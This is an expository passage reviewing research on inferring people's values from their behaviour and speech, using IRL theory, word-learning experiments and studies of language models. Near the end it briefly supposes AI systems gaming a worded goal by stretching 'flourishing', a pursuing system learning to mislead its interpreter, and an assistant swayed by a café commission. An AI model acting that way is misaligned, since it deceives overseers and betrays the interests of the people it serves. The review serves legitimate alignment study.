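Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues proved two guarantees about the rewards left in the set. If some blend of the people's behaviour comes close to the best behaviour and their stated limits are tight, the best behaviour will do well under every remaining reward. The same can hold when nobody comes close, as long as the people's behaviour is varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards. One standard method gives each person their own β, and another learns from a ranking of the people. In some problems, both kept a constant error even when the first guarantee became arbitrarily tight.

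The method needs a further rule to exclude a reward that treats every option as equally good, because nobody can fall short under such a reward. The stated limits on how far people fall short also have to be true. To say that Ann's colleague is at most 0.1 short of the best, we must already know something about how well he does by his own standards. We may be able to measure that for a warehouse robot's operator, but for the smoker it is what we were trying to find out.

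### Predicting Ann and acting for her

An app that suggests places Ann already goes to only has to predict what she will do, but an assistant that arranges her lunches or plans her week in an unfamiliar city has to know more. The table shows when each unknown causes problems.

| What the observer doesn't know | Predicting her in the same circumstances | Predicting her in new circumstances | Acting for her |
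|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the rewards related by potential shaping is hers | Harmless | Can mislead | Harmless until circumstances change |
| What she believes | Harmless | Can mislead, especially if she learns something new | Can mislead even now |
| Which of her actions are mistakes | Harmless | Harmless if the observer knows what she would do there | Can lead to the opposite of what she wants |

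The first row is reassuring for systems like route planners, which mostly work on the roads where they learned. The beliefs in the second row matter sooner, because an assistant may know things that Ann doesn't. If it knows that the park is open, it has to decide whether to tell her, take her there or book the usual table, and her past lunches don't show which she would want. It could tell her, which takes little effort and would produce new evidence of her preferences.

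The last row is unusual because better predictions of Ann's behaviour never fix the problem. An assistant that knew exactly what Ann would do in every possible situation could still be wrong about what she wants.

It would help if Ann could object. If the assistant books the café and she complains, it can try somewhere else. But a complaint is also behaviour, and the anti-rational Ann would complain about exactly the lunches she likes, so the assistant has to assume that people usually object to things they don't want. That assumption is much weaker than softmax, but the assistant still can't get it from watching her.

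## Do the word-learning results apply to learning values?

Nobody guessed "think" or "like" from silent video, and an observer can't be sure of Ann's values from her lunches alone. It's tempting to join the two failures into one argument:

1. Adults who watch silent scenes can't work out that a speaker is saying "think" or "like", even though they know both words and have both ideas.
2. What people value is at least as hidden as what they think.
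3. We should therefore expect a machine that only watches people to miss what they value.

Few researchers have linked the two fields, so this argument is an inference from both. The weaker conclusion that watching people leaves a lot about their values unsettled is probably right. Its main support is the mathematics of inferring values from behaviour, because the word-guessing experiments did not measure how well people infer values.

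### What the two problems have in common

In both problems, some rival answers fit every observation equally well, so more observations of the same kind don't help to choose between them. Every hunt fits both "chase" and "flee", and Ann's lunches fit both a preference for the café and a false belief about the park.

A different kind of evidence can still help. Gillette and colleagues tested students on 24 verbs. Students who saw only silent clips never guessed 12 of them, but students who saw only the structure of the mothers' sentences guessed those 12 correctly 65% of the time, compared with 38% for the other 12. News that the park is open could similarly help in Ann's case.

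Gillette and colleagues argue that there must be some reliable way to learn words for "invisible, odorless thoughts and desires", because children do learn those words. We can't use the same argument to conclude that there is enough evidence to work out all of another person's values, because we don't know that anyone has ever done so.

### Guessing a word and explaining an action

The silent videos tested whether people could guess which word a mother was saying, not whether they could tell what she wanted, though the high score for "come" suggests that they could sometimes do both.

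*Why Verbs are Harder to Learn than Nouns* (Fleischman and Roy, 2005), a paper on a computer model of word learning, gives an example that helps to separate inferring goals from learning words. Someone hears the made-up word "grok" while a player in a video game clicks on a door. The player may be looking for an axe or letting another player in, and usually only one of these is true. Anyone inferring goals from actions, as in IRL, has to choose between them. A word learner also has to choose between descriptions of the same action. Even if the player is after the axe, "grok" could mean "find the axe", "open the door" or "go to the door".

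Twelve students played the game in pairs. One gave spoken instructions and the other followed them without speaking. The model first inferred the player's goals from the actions, using rules such as "finding the axe involves opening a door, going through it and opening a chest". It then matched the spoken words to the goals and to the smaller actions within them. After training on four games from each pair, the model interpreted the instructions in a fifth. It got 65% of the nouns right but only 44% of the verbs, although verbs had appeared more often in training.

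Verbs were harder to learn because each possible description of a click has its own action, while the object often stays the same. For example, "open the door" and "go to the door" both include the door, so the model could choose the wrong description and still get "door" right.

The model had inferred a goal before it made these mistakes, so failing to guess a verb is weak evidence that an observer has misread what someone is trying to do. The students watching the mothers may often have understood the scene and missed only the word.

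We can't conclude that inferring goals is easy, though, because Fleischman and Roy wrote the rules by hand, revised them until they fitted every game, and marked which action each instruction went with. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for what people want from life.

### Are values as hidden as thoughts?

Some desires, such as a mother's wish for her child to come back, are easier to see than thoughts. But many things people care about never show in their behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, which most people feel strongly about but have never had a chance to show.

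De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem, and it gets worse as machines become more capable. A music app only has to predict which songs someone will like, but a system that can affect almost anything would need to know how people feel about events that have never happened, including new kinds of catastrophe.

The proposed solution is that people's values depend on each other in predictable ways. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because a scorpion threatens things that the cousin almost certainly cares about, such as health. In simplified form, the rule is

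value of an outcome = its value for its own sake + the difference it makes to other things the person values

Suppose Miriam considers having the flu 10 units worse than not having it, and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccine is worth 1.5 units to her, or nothing if she thinks she is already immune. Conversely, an observer who sees Miriam get a flu shot can conclude that she probably wants to avoid the flu.

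De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL tends to miss this. A system that saw Miriam get the shot might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding, and never learn that she wants to avoid the flu. This criticism is fair for a model that leaves out the vaccine's purpose. But IRL can represent actions as steps towards something else, as in the case where Ann visits the café for tomorrow's cake, and de Font-Reaulx agrees that the basic tools exist. The remaining difficulty is that both explanations fit a single flu shot.

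This resembles the problem with "grok", although the comparison is an inference. "Miriam wants the vaccine" and "Miriam wants to stay healthy" are both true, just as the player was both opening a door and looking for an axe. A word learner has to work out which description the speaker chose, but a machine helping Miriam needs to know her whole chain of reasons, because she will want something else if the vaccine stops working.

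Inferring a person's values from their other values avoids one limit of observing behaviour, but it relies on knowledge that doesn't come from observing that person. De Font-Reaulx had no observations of Macron's cousin, only an understanding of what people generally care about. The method also seems less useful for things people like for their own sake, since we couldn't infer from Miriam's other values whether she prefers anchovies to tuna. De Font-Reaulx doesn't settle whether a machine should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they wrongly think it is harmless.

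### Values as concepts with feelings attached

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argues that researchers have been trying to teach machines human values without a satisfactory definition of them. It mainly criticises the utility function, which represents what someone would choose but not why. In an experiment called "Less Is More", children choose between a tray of five treats and a tray of two, knowing that they will get the treats on the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five. An observer who assumed that their choices reflected their preferences would conclude that they want fewer treats.

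Wanting and liking also involve different processes in the brain, so people can crave something they don't enjoy. Sotala suggests, as a preliminary guess, that liking matters more than wanting when a machine is learning what we value.

Sotala defines human values as concepts that people associate with past rewards and that therefore carry a good or bad feeling. For example, someone who was attacked on a street may feel afraid at the thought of walking there again. Some concepts keep their appeal after the original reward has gone, and people then value them for their own sake.

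Sotala contrasts this with a 2015 proposal by Eren Sezener, which equates a person's values with a reward function and searches for the simplest program that could have produced the person's actions. Sotala objects that a single reward function seems unable to represent inner conflict and gives no obvious way to extend someone's values to new situations. The search would also be undermined by Armstrong and Mindermann's result that simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

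If Sotala is right, values are about as hidden as thoughts, because they consist of a person's concepts and feelings, and choices are only indirect signs of them. But the evidence for this definition is limited. Sotala says that it doesn't yet make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people with addictions act against their own wishes. Reward functions also explain this behaviour badly.

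### Shared words and personal values

English speakers share the meaning of "think", but evidence about one person's values may be misleading about another's. A machine therefore can't simply pool its observations of different people.

Word learning may help with part of learning values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines values as "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour". Each value has a name, such as efficiency, and a function that scores how well each option serves it. For travellers choosing a route, the efficiency score could be based on travel time, with shorter trips scoring higher.

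A machine could perhaps learn from everybody what efficiency means, as a child learns a word. It would then need evidence about Ann only to find out how much efficiency matters to her. This should work less well for values such as fairness, because people disagree about what is fair as well as how much fairness matters.

Another difference is that IRL can use years of someone's choices, while the students saw a few minutes of video for each word. Longer clips helped the students with verbs, so a longer record of choices might reveal more about values. But longer clips didn't help with "think" or "like", and ten more years of Ann choosing the same lunches would reveal nothing new about her values.

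### When the person lacks a concept

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) come closest to treating concepts and values together, in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They imagine someone standing in a bike lane while waiting to cross a road. An observer who assumes that everyone knows what a bike lane is might conclude that this person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a situation a construal. Standard IRL assumes that people plan with an accurate picture of where each step leads, and infers only the reward:

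P(reward | path) ∝ P(path | reward) × P(reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Their version infers the reward and the construal together:

P(reward, construal | path) ∝ P(path | reward, construal) × P(reward, construal)

Here the observer asks which combination of wishes and construal would make the path probable. In this formalism, lacking the concept of a bike lane is the same as having wrong expectations about what will happen in one, so it is the same kind of problem as Ann's false belief about the park.

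They also give a formula for the most a machine could lose by ignoring construals. The limit is higher when rewards are larger, the future counts for more, or the person's picture is further from the truth. The actual loss may be smaller, and the limit can be too loose to be useful. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a person who thinks an open door is locked, the limit is 180 times the largest possible reward, but no two policies can differ in value by more than 20 times that reward. The simulations are better evidence that ignoring construals causes real mistakes.

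In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't notice that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant.

The researchers turned this into three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood in the way, some with paler squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. One simulated walker preferred pink but didn't notice the notches, so it went to pink in the one maze where an ordinary path led there and to yellow in the other two.

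Standard IRL confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow, which the walker visited more often, but the joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink. The maze with an ordinary path to both goals was crucial, because in the other two mazes a walker who ignores notches takes much the same path whichever goal they prefer.

The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had noticed the notches and which goal the walker preferred.

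| Walker | People who got the preference right |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | 99% |
| Prefers pink, doesn't notice notches | 70% |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | 98% |
| Prefers yellow, doesn't notice notches | 98% |

Most people avoided the mistake that standard IRL made, though 30% got the hard case wrong. People's answers correlated with the joint model's at 0.97 and with the standard model's at 0.76, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions also helped people a lot by explaining that walkers might overlook the notches and that each walker always went to their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. Someone watching on a real street would have to think of the bike lane explanation without being prompted.

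Rane and colleagues give everyday examples of the mistake. People who don't claim financial aid may not know that they are eligible, and a driver who moves towards a car in the blind spot doesn't want to hit it. The researchers accept that real situations have countless features, and that their model, in which they specified the possible construals by hand, would not be enough to handle them.

### When the machine lacks the concept

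The observer in the maze experiment knew every concept that the walker might or might not have. A machine watching people could be missing the concepts itself. This makes the argument stronger, because a machine without the idea of thinking should do no better than the students did from the same scenes. (A language model picks up many human concepts from text, but then it isn't only watching.)

Showing the machine examples of good outcomes may not be enough either. The online essay *Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong* points out that many other ideas would fit the same examples about as well. One is "things that people choose as examples of good outcomes", which fits every example but would also cover something bad that had tricked people into choosing it.

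A commenter on another essay, *Communicating concepts in value learning*, imagines showing a very capable AI millions of good burritos and millions of bad ones, then asking it to make a good one. The AI makes one containing a tiny self-copying robot. None of the bad burritos had a robot inside, and the new burrito otherwise resembles the good ones. The essay's author replied that it would help if the AI also saw what happened when people ate burritos. As with the hard verbs, a different kind of evidence might help where more scans of burritos could not.

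Children also have far more possible meanings to consider than their evidence can rule out, yet they mostly learn the right ones. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain how people can learn a word from one or a few examples by combining them with prior knowledge of which meanings are plausible. Bloom (2001), in *Précis of How Children Learn the Meanings of Words*, credits children with a rich understanding of other people's minds, as well as an ability to acquire concepts and use clues from sentences. If these accounts are right, children don't learn words by observation alone. A machine would need something in place of this knowledge to learn as much from the same evidence.

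### Which comes first, concepts or values?

Rane and colleagues hold that a machine has to share people's concepts before it can learn their values. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) similarly argues that AI developers should first make sure a machine represents situations in a way that fits with people's representations. It accepts that current methods of training AI on human preferences work well where the representations already fit.

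Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, argues that learning human concepts also depends on learning human values. Miles was responding to a proposal, known as ELK, to teach an AI only human concepts instead of human values. The AI would answer factual questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and people would decide whether to go ahead with a plan. Miles objects that a sufficiently strange situation forces people to revise their concepts, and that how they revise them depends on what they care about. He concludes that an AI that had learned only from factual questions couldn't predict the revisions.

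Miles gives no historical example, but one of Sotala's fits. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". When people invented aeroplanes, every long flight became a possible trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. The concept of owning land changed because people wanted to fly and landowners lost little by it. Someone who knew the old concept perfectly, but not what people cared about, could not have predicted the change.

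Miles offers an argument, not a proof, about situations far outside past experience. A machine could still learn ordinary concepts from factual questions and use them to infer ordinary values.

Even if concepts require values and values require concepts, a machine might learn both by starting with those that are easy to observe and using each to improve its grasp of the other. The same kind of circularity objection was raised against syntactic bootstrapping, and the answer was that children start with a few easy nouns and build up from there. The comparison is only an analogy, since none of these studies tested whether a machine can learn values this way.

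The analogy between learning words and learning values is weakest for new situations. A child learning "think" can rely on adults who already know what the word means, but a machine learning values may face questions that people have not yet settled. Before there were aeroplanes, for example, no one had needed to decide whether a landowner could forbid a flight over their land.

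## Does language reveal values that behaviour leaves hidden?

We can't tell from Ann's lunches whether she prefers the café or wrongly believes that the park is closed, but she could tell us in a sentence. Sentences were similarly helpful in word learning, where students correctly guessed fewer than 8% of the mothers' verbs from silent clips but 75% from written sentences with only the verb missing.

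A child can learn the word "think" from anyone, but a machine that learns Ann's values from what she says has to rely on Ann, who may be tactful, vague or mistaken about herself.

### What a remark is worth

Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so an observer can use Bayes' rule to infer a speaker's beliefs and preferences from it. Suppose Ann goes to the café for lunch either because she prefers it or because she would rather be in the park but wrongly thinks it is closed. Suppose also, with invented figures, that she would complain about the park being closed at 1 lunch in 1,000 in the first case and 1 in 20 in the second. A single complaint then multiplies the odds of the false belief by 50, whereas a visit to the café leaves them unchanged because she would go there in either case.

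Ann's silence is also evidence. Each lunch without a grumble multiplies the odds that she holds the false belief by about 0.95, so after 50 such lunches an observer who started at 50% would give it only a 7% chance. If Ann does hold the false belief but doesn't chat at lunch, the observer will become confident of the wrong answer. The observer needs an accurate model of when people speak, just as inferring preferences from choices requires an accurate model of how people choose.

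Linguists and psychologists have models of how speakers choose words and how listeners interpret them. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she didn't eat them all, because she would then have said "all", even though "some" would still be literally true. The Rational Speech Acts framework describes this reasoning mathematically. It starts with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. The speaker chooses words by softmax, favouring those that would best convey the intended meaning to that listener. The real listener then infers from the words what the speaker had in mind.

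### Advice for mushroom pickers

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) apply this reasoning to values in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*. They build on inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 for machines whose programmers write a reward function by hand. The machine treats the written function as evidence of what the programmers wanted rather than taking it literally. Sumers and colleagues treat ordinary speech the same way.

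In their example, a guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. Green mushrooms are worth 2, red ones 0 and blue ones −2. Spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Each patch contains three of the nine types. The guide knows these values and the tourist doesn't. The guide can give an instruction, such as "pick the spotted red one", or a description, such as "green is worth 2". The worth of an utterance to the guide is

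(1/H) × tourist's reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × tourist's average reward in other patches

where H, the horizon, is the number of patches the tourist will visit. If the tourist will visit only this patch, an instruction works best. It is much less useful later, because only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom. As H grows, descriptions become better, and eventually the guide does best to say that green is good even if there is no green mushroom in sight.

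The listener can reverse this reasoning. "Pick the spotted red one" may imply little more than that it is better than the other two in the patch. In simulations, a listener that wrongly assumed the guide was thinking of many patches did worse than one that took the words literally, because it drew general lessons from advice about a single patch. A listener that inferred the horizon along with the rewards avoided this mistake.

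In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) then tested the model with people. Ninety-nine participants each advised 28 tourists, choosing instructions or descriptions from menus. Participants could see the tourist's first patch and how many unknown patches would follow. They mostly gave instructions when there was only one patch and descriptions when there were more.

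The researchers calculated how much a tourist would earn in other patches after a single piece of advice. Choosing at random would earn 0 on average, and choosing perfectly would earn 1.75. A tourist who took the advice literally would earn 0.79. Two tourists who each assumed a fixed horizon for the guide would earn 0.83 and 0.91, and one who inferred the guide's horizon would earn 0.94, a little over half the maximum. Most of the improvement over literal listening came from instructions, because a tourist can infer more about the guide's values from them than their literal meaning conveys.

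Advice also reduced the points lost through trial and error. Over 25 picks, a simulated learner without advice lost 12.1 points compared with perfect choices. One that took the advice literally lost 10.2, and one that knew the guide's horizon lost 9.4.

The theory also predicted that guides would exaggerate when it helped, for example by saying that spots were worth 2. But people regularly chose the less profitable true statement, so a listener could trust them more than the theory assumed. The guides had learned in training exactly what each mushroom was worth, so the experiment shows that people can pass on values they know, but it doesn't test how well they know their own.

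### Showing and telling

Robots can learn from words and actions together, and each can supply information the other lacks. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who takes the wheel of a semi-autonomous car to avoid a traffic cone and steers into a puddle. The correction alone might mean that she dislikes cones, prefers the other lane or likes puddles. If she also says "Stay away from the cones!", the other explanations become unlikely.

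In their system, a language model estimates which features of the road the driver's words refer to, how much the reward for each should change, and how clear the words are. The update relies mostly on the words if they are clear, but gives the steering more weight if they are vague, for example if the driver only says "Stay away!"

With a simulated robot arm and simulated users, the error in the inferred reward was 0.102 from physical corrections alone, 0.043 from words alone and 0.044 from both. Adding corrections to words did not reduce the error, though the language model already had information about what the corrections had changed. With 15 non-expert drivers, the combination was reliably better than either source alone. Real people spoke less precisely than the simulated users. One said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and another said "coin" instead of "cone", which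 the system interpreted correctly because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used language to tell a robot which parts of a demonstration to ignore. For example, a person guides a robot arm carrying a coffee mug in a curve around a laptop. The curve also takes the mug closer to someone sitting nearby, so the robot might infer that it should stay close to people. If the person says "Stay away from the laptop", a language model (GPT-4o) marks the laptop and the robot's hand as relevant. Training then penalises the reward function for reacting to anything else. An earlier method that used the instruction without this step needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

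Demonstrations can also clarify words. When the instruction was only "Stay away", GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path and worked out the intended instruction 76% of the time. Similarly, once the sentence had narrowed the options, the boy's mistake about his grandmother helped viewers interpret "gorp" as "think".

A robot can also ask people about their goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) simulated a robot helping someone cook one of 30 dishes. The robot was not told what the 30 dishes were. The simulated cook made a vague request, such as "something sweet and healthy", and took turns with the robot. The table gives averages over 967 meals of about 23 steps each.

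| What the robot used | Unnecessary steps per meal | How often its best guess was right |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
| Words only | 11.4 | 45% |
| Words and actions | 4.9 | 58% |
| Words, actions and questions | 3.1 | 79% |

Combining words and actions more than halved the unnecessary steps, although the robot's best guess was only a little more accurate. Its top three guesses included the right dish 98% of the time, so it made sense to fetch tomatoes, for example, if all three dishes needed them. Part of the gain over words alone came from planning, because the words-only robot chose one step at a time without looking ahead.

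The robot had to ask questions to identify the dish, about two per meal. It chose questions that would best divide the remaining possibilities, such as "Do you want something warm or chilled?", and asked only when it was uncertain enough to justify interrupting. An assistant could similarly ask Ann where she would eat if the park were open, since no record of her lunches would show this.

A robot that had the list of 30 dishes took only 2.1 unnecessary steps using the cook's actions alone, though it also used a different method. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in coming up with the possible dishes. The simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds, and the researchers tested the system with only three real people.

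Apart from those three people, the real and simulated users in these robot studies conveyed goals or preferences that the researchers had chosen. Words clearly help people convey a goal they have in mind, but their values may be harder to put into words.

### What language models already know about people

Behaviour alone can't separate what someone wants from their mistakes, so an observer has to make assumptions about how people act. Armstrong and Mindermann suggested that a machine might learn these assumptions from what people write. Large language models are now trained on enormous amounts of text, including many passages in which people explain, excuse and regret what they and others did.

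Suppose a chess grandmaster makes a weak move. In a match for a large cash prize, we assume it was a mistake. Against the grandmaster's young daughter, who is just learning the game, it may be deliberate, because a parent may want her to win. We interpret the same move differently because we know what prizes and children mean to people. A language model can learn this from text and use it to infer goals from a description of someone's behaviour.

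This is consistent with the theorem, because the assumptions come from people's writing rather than from the behaviour the model has to explain. The theorem also applies to speech, since the mushroom listener could learn from the guide only by assuming that the guide wanted to help. Language models make such assumptions easy to obtain, but we still have to trust the assumptions.

A model might write perceptively about human flourishing without meaning what we mean by "human" and "flourishing". One reply is that text reflects the world closely enough for a capable model to learn what words refer to. The problem is more serious for a system that pursues a goal stated in words, because it may be easier to stretch the meaning of "flourishing" than to make people flourish. Developers could have one system interpret the goal and another pursue it, but the second might then learn to mislead the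 first.

A model also has to extend these concepts to new cases as people would, but people may not have decided how. When aeroplanes first crossed private land, for example, it was unclear whether they were trespassing.

*Agentic-Priors* (2026) tests how useful this knowledge is for predicting one person's choices. It compares two ways of using a language model on seven datasets of choices about transport, cars, consumer goods and finance. In one, the model reads a person's past choices and predicts the next. In the other, it only supplies a starting estimate of how much that person cares about each feature of the options, and Bayes' rule updates the estimate after every choice. Direct prediction was never significantly better, and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. In these tests, the model's general knowledge of people worked better as a starting point for Bayesian updating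 than as a replacement for it.

### Inferring values from a month of chat

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested whether a language model can infer someone's values from casual conversation. Twenty people in their twenties, recruited through the researchers' own networks, spent several weeks chatting with a bot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 about topics such as work, friends and dinner. Each person also completed a standard 57-question survey that measures 19 values, such as security, tradition and achievement, on a scale from 1 to 6. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same survey for them.

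The model's scores matched people's own 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random answers would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time if people's answers were evenly spread, so the model did somewhat better than chance. The correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.58. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

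The model made some errors on topics that participants didn't mention. One man never mentioned national security, so the model inferred that he didn't think about it and gave it 2 out of 6, whereas he had given it 5. After reading the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer, so a fluent account of someone's values can change what they say their values are. For another participant, the model inferred the right score on the same question from his interest in strategy games and his plans to study law.

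When participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the chart based on their own survey answers. The other five preferred the model's, and one of them realised she had misread some of the survey questions. So when the two charts differ, the model is not always wrong. Newer models may do better, but they too will have little evidence about subjects that never come up.

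### Do people want what they say they want?

Psychologists have doubted since at least the 1970s that people know why they make the judgements they do. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their judgements with a plausible theory of what should have influenced them.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from AI with how they scored its answers. The participants first rated the importance of seven qualities, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then put their own questions to several of 21 AI models and scored 29,347 answers on a 100-point scale.

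Longer answers scored higher, by 5.6 points per standard deviation of length, though the survey hadn't asked about length. The researchers also measured features of the text that should correspond to the seven qualities, such as the density of numbers and names for "factual". People who said a quality mattered to them gave hardly any more weight to the matching feature.

People seemed not to know what they wanted partly because most of the text features used as measures barely corresponded to the qualities that readers perceived. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each AI model, stated priorities did predict scores. People who said they valued creativity, for example, tended to give relatively higher scores to models that others found creative. The effect was small, about 0.9 points for each step in priority.

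Specific requests were informative too. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. Ann's general claim that she loves the outdoors may similarly tell us less about her lunches than a complaint that the café is stuffy. (This comparison is an inference, since the study concerned only AI answers.)

Stated and revealed preferences can also differ because the behaviour is misleading. A machine that always gave actions more weight than words would keep buying cigarettes for a smoker who says she wants to quit.

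### Polite and conventional talk

Much talk about the mind is formulaic. Someone who says "I think I want a cookie" is probably asking for a cookie, not reporting a thought about a desire. A machine that took every "I think" as a report of a belief would often misunderstand people.

Speech is still useful evidence, because a listener who knows a convention can allow for it. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues fitted to people's choices in 2020. Participants in the 2020 study imagined telling a friend what they thought of, say, the friend's cake. When they wanted to be both kind and informative about a terrible cake, they tended to choose indirect phrases such as "not amazing".

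The model assumes that a speaker weighs three aims: conveying the truth, making the listener feel good and giving a certain impression of themselves. From what someone says about cakes of known quality, it can infer how much each aim matters to them. A tactful remark can therefore reveal a value that the speaker never mentions, such as concern for a friend's feelings. The same approach might work for "I think I want a cookie", but these studies didn't test such phrases.

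### The average and the individual

A language model learns from text written by millions of people, so what it learns about human values may not describe any one of them. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) found that this matters even for the narrow question of which chatbot is best. The paper ranked AI models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and found that the overall ranking did not match the preferences of most of these users.

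Chen and colleagues found stable differences in what people rewarded, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to measure those differences well. Adding information about the individual improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general like improved them by 1.11 points.

With a new user, then, an assistant may do best to start by assuming they want what most people want, and rely less on that assumption as it sees more of their own words and choices. This approach is riskiest for people with unusual values who say little, because the assistant will keep treating them as average.

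### Stating values and acting on them

A system that can describe Ann's values accurately may still not act on them. Similarly, people sometimes give a friend good advice and ignore it themselves. A model can acquire the two abilities in different parts of its training, since it can learn from text what people value without learning to pursue it.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether language models' stated preferences carry over into their behaviour. Seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between pairs of outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries and policy. The stated preferences were very consistent. For each model and topic, a single ranking fitted to some of the choices predicted the rest with 94% accuracy on average. In the behavioural experiments that followed, however, these preferences did not work as incentives.

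Murthy and colleagues applied the politeness model to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Telling these systems to be kind or informative shifted the balance between the two aims more than the same instruction did in people.

Researchers who want to know what a model values therefore face a problem like that of Ann's observer. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences together with its shortcomings, such as repeating earlier choices, looking only one step ahead or choosing at random. Unlike Ann's observer, researchers can put a model in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail each time. They could, for example, check whether an assistant that says Ann's health matters most still recommends a walk to the park when the café pays it a commission.
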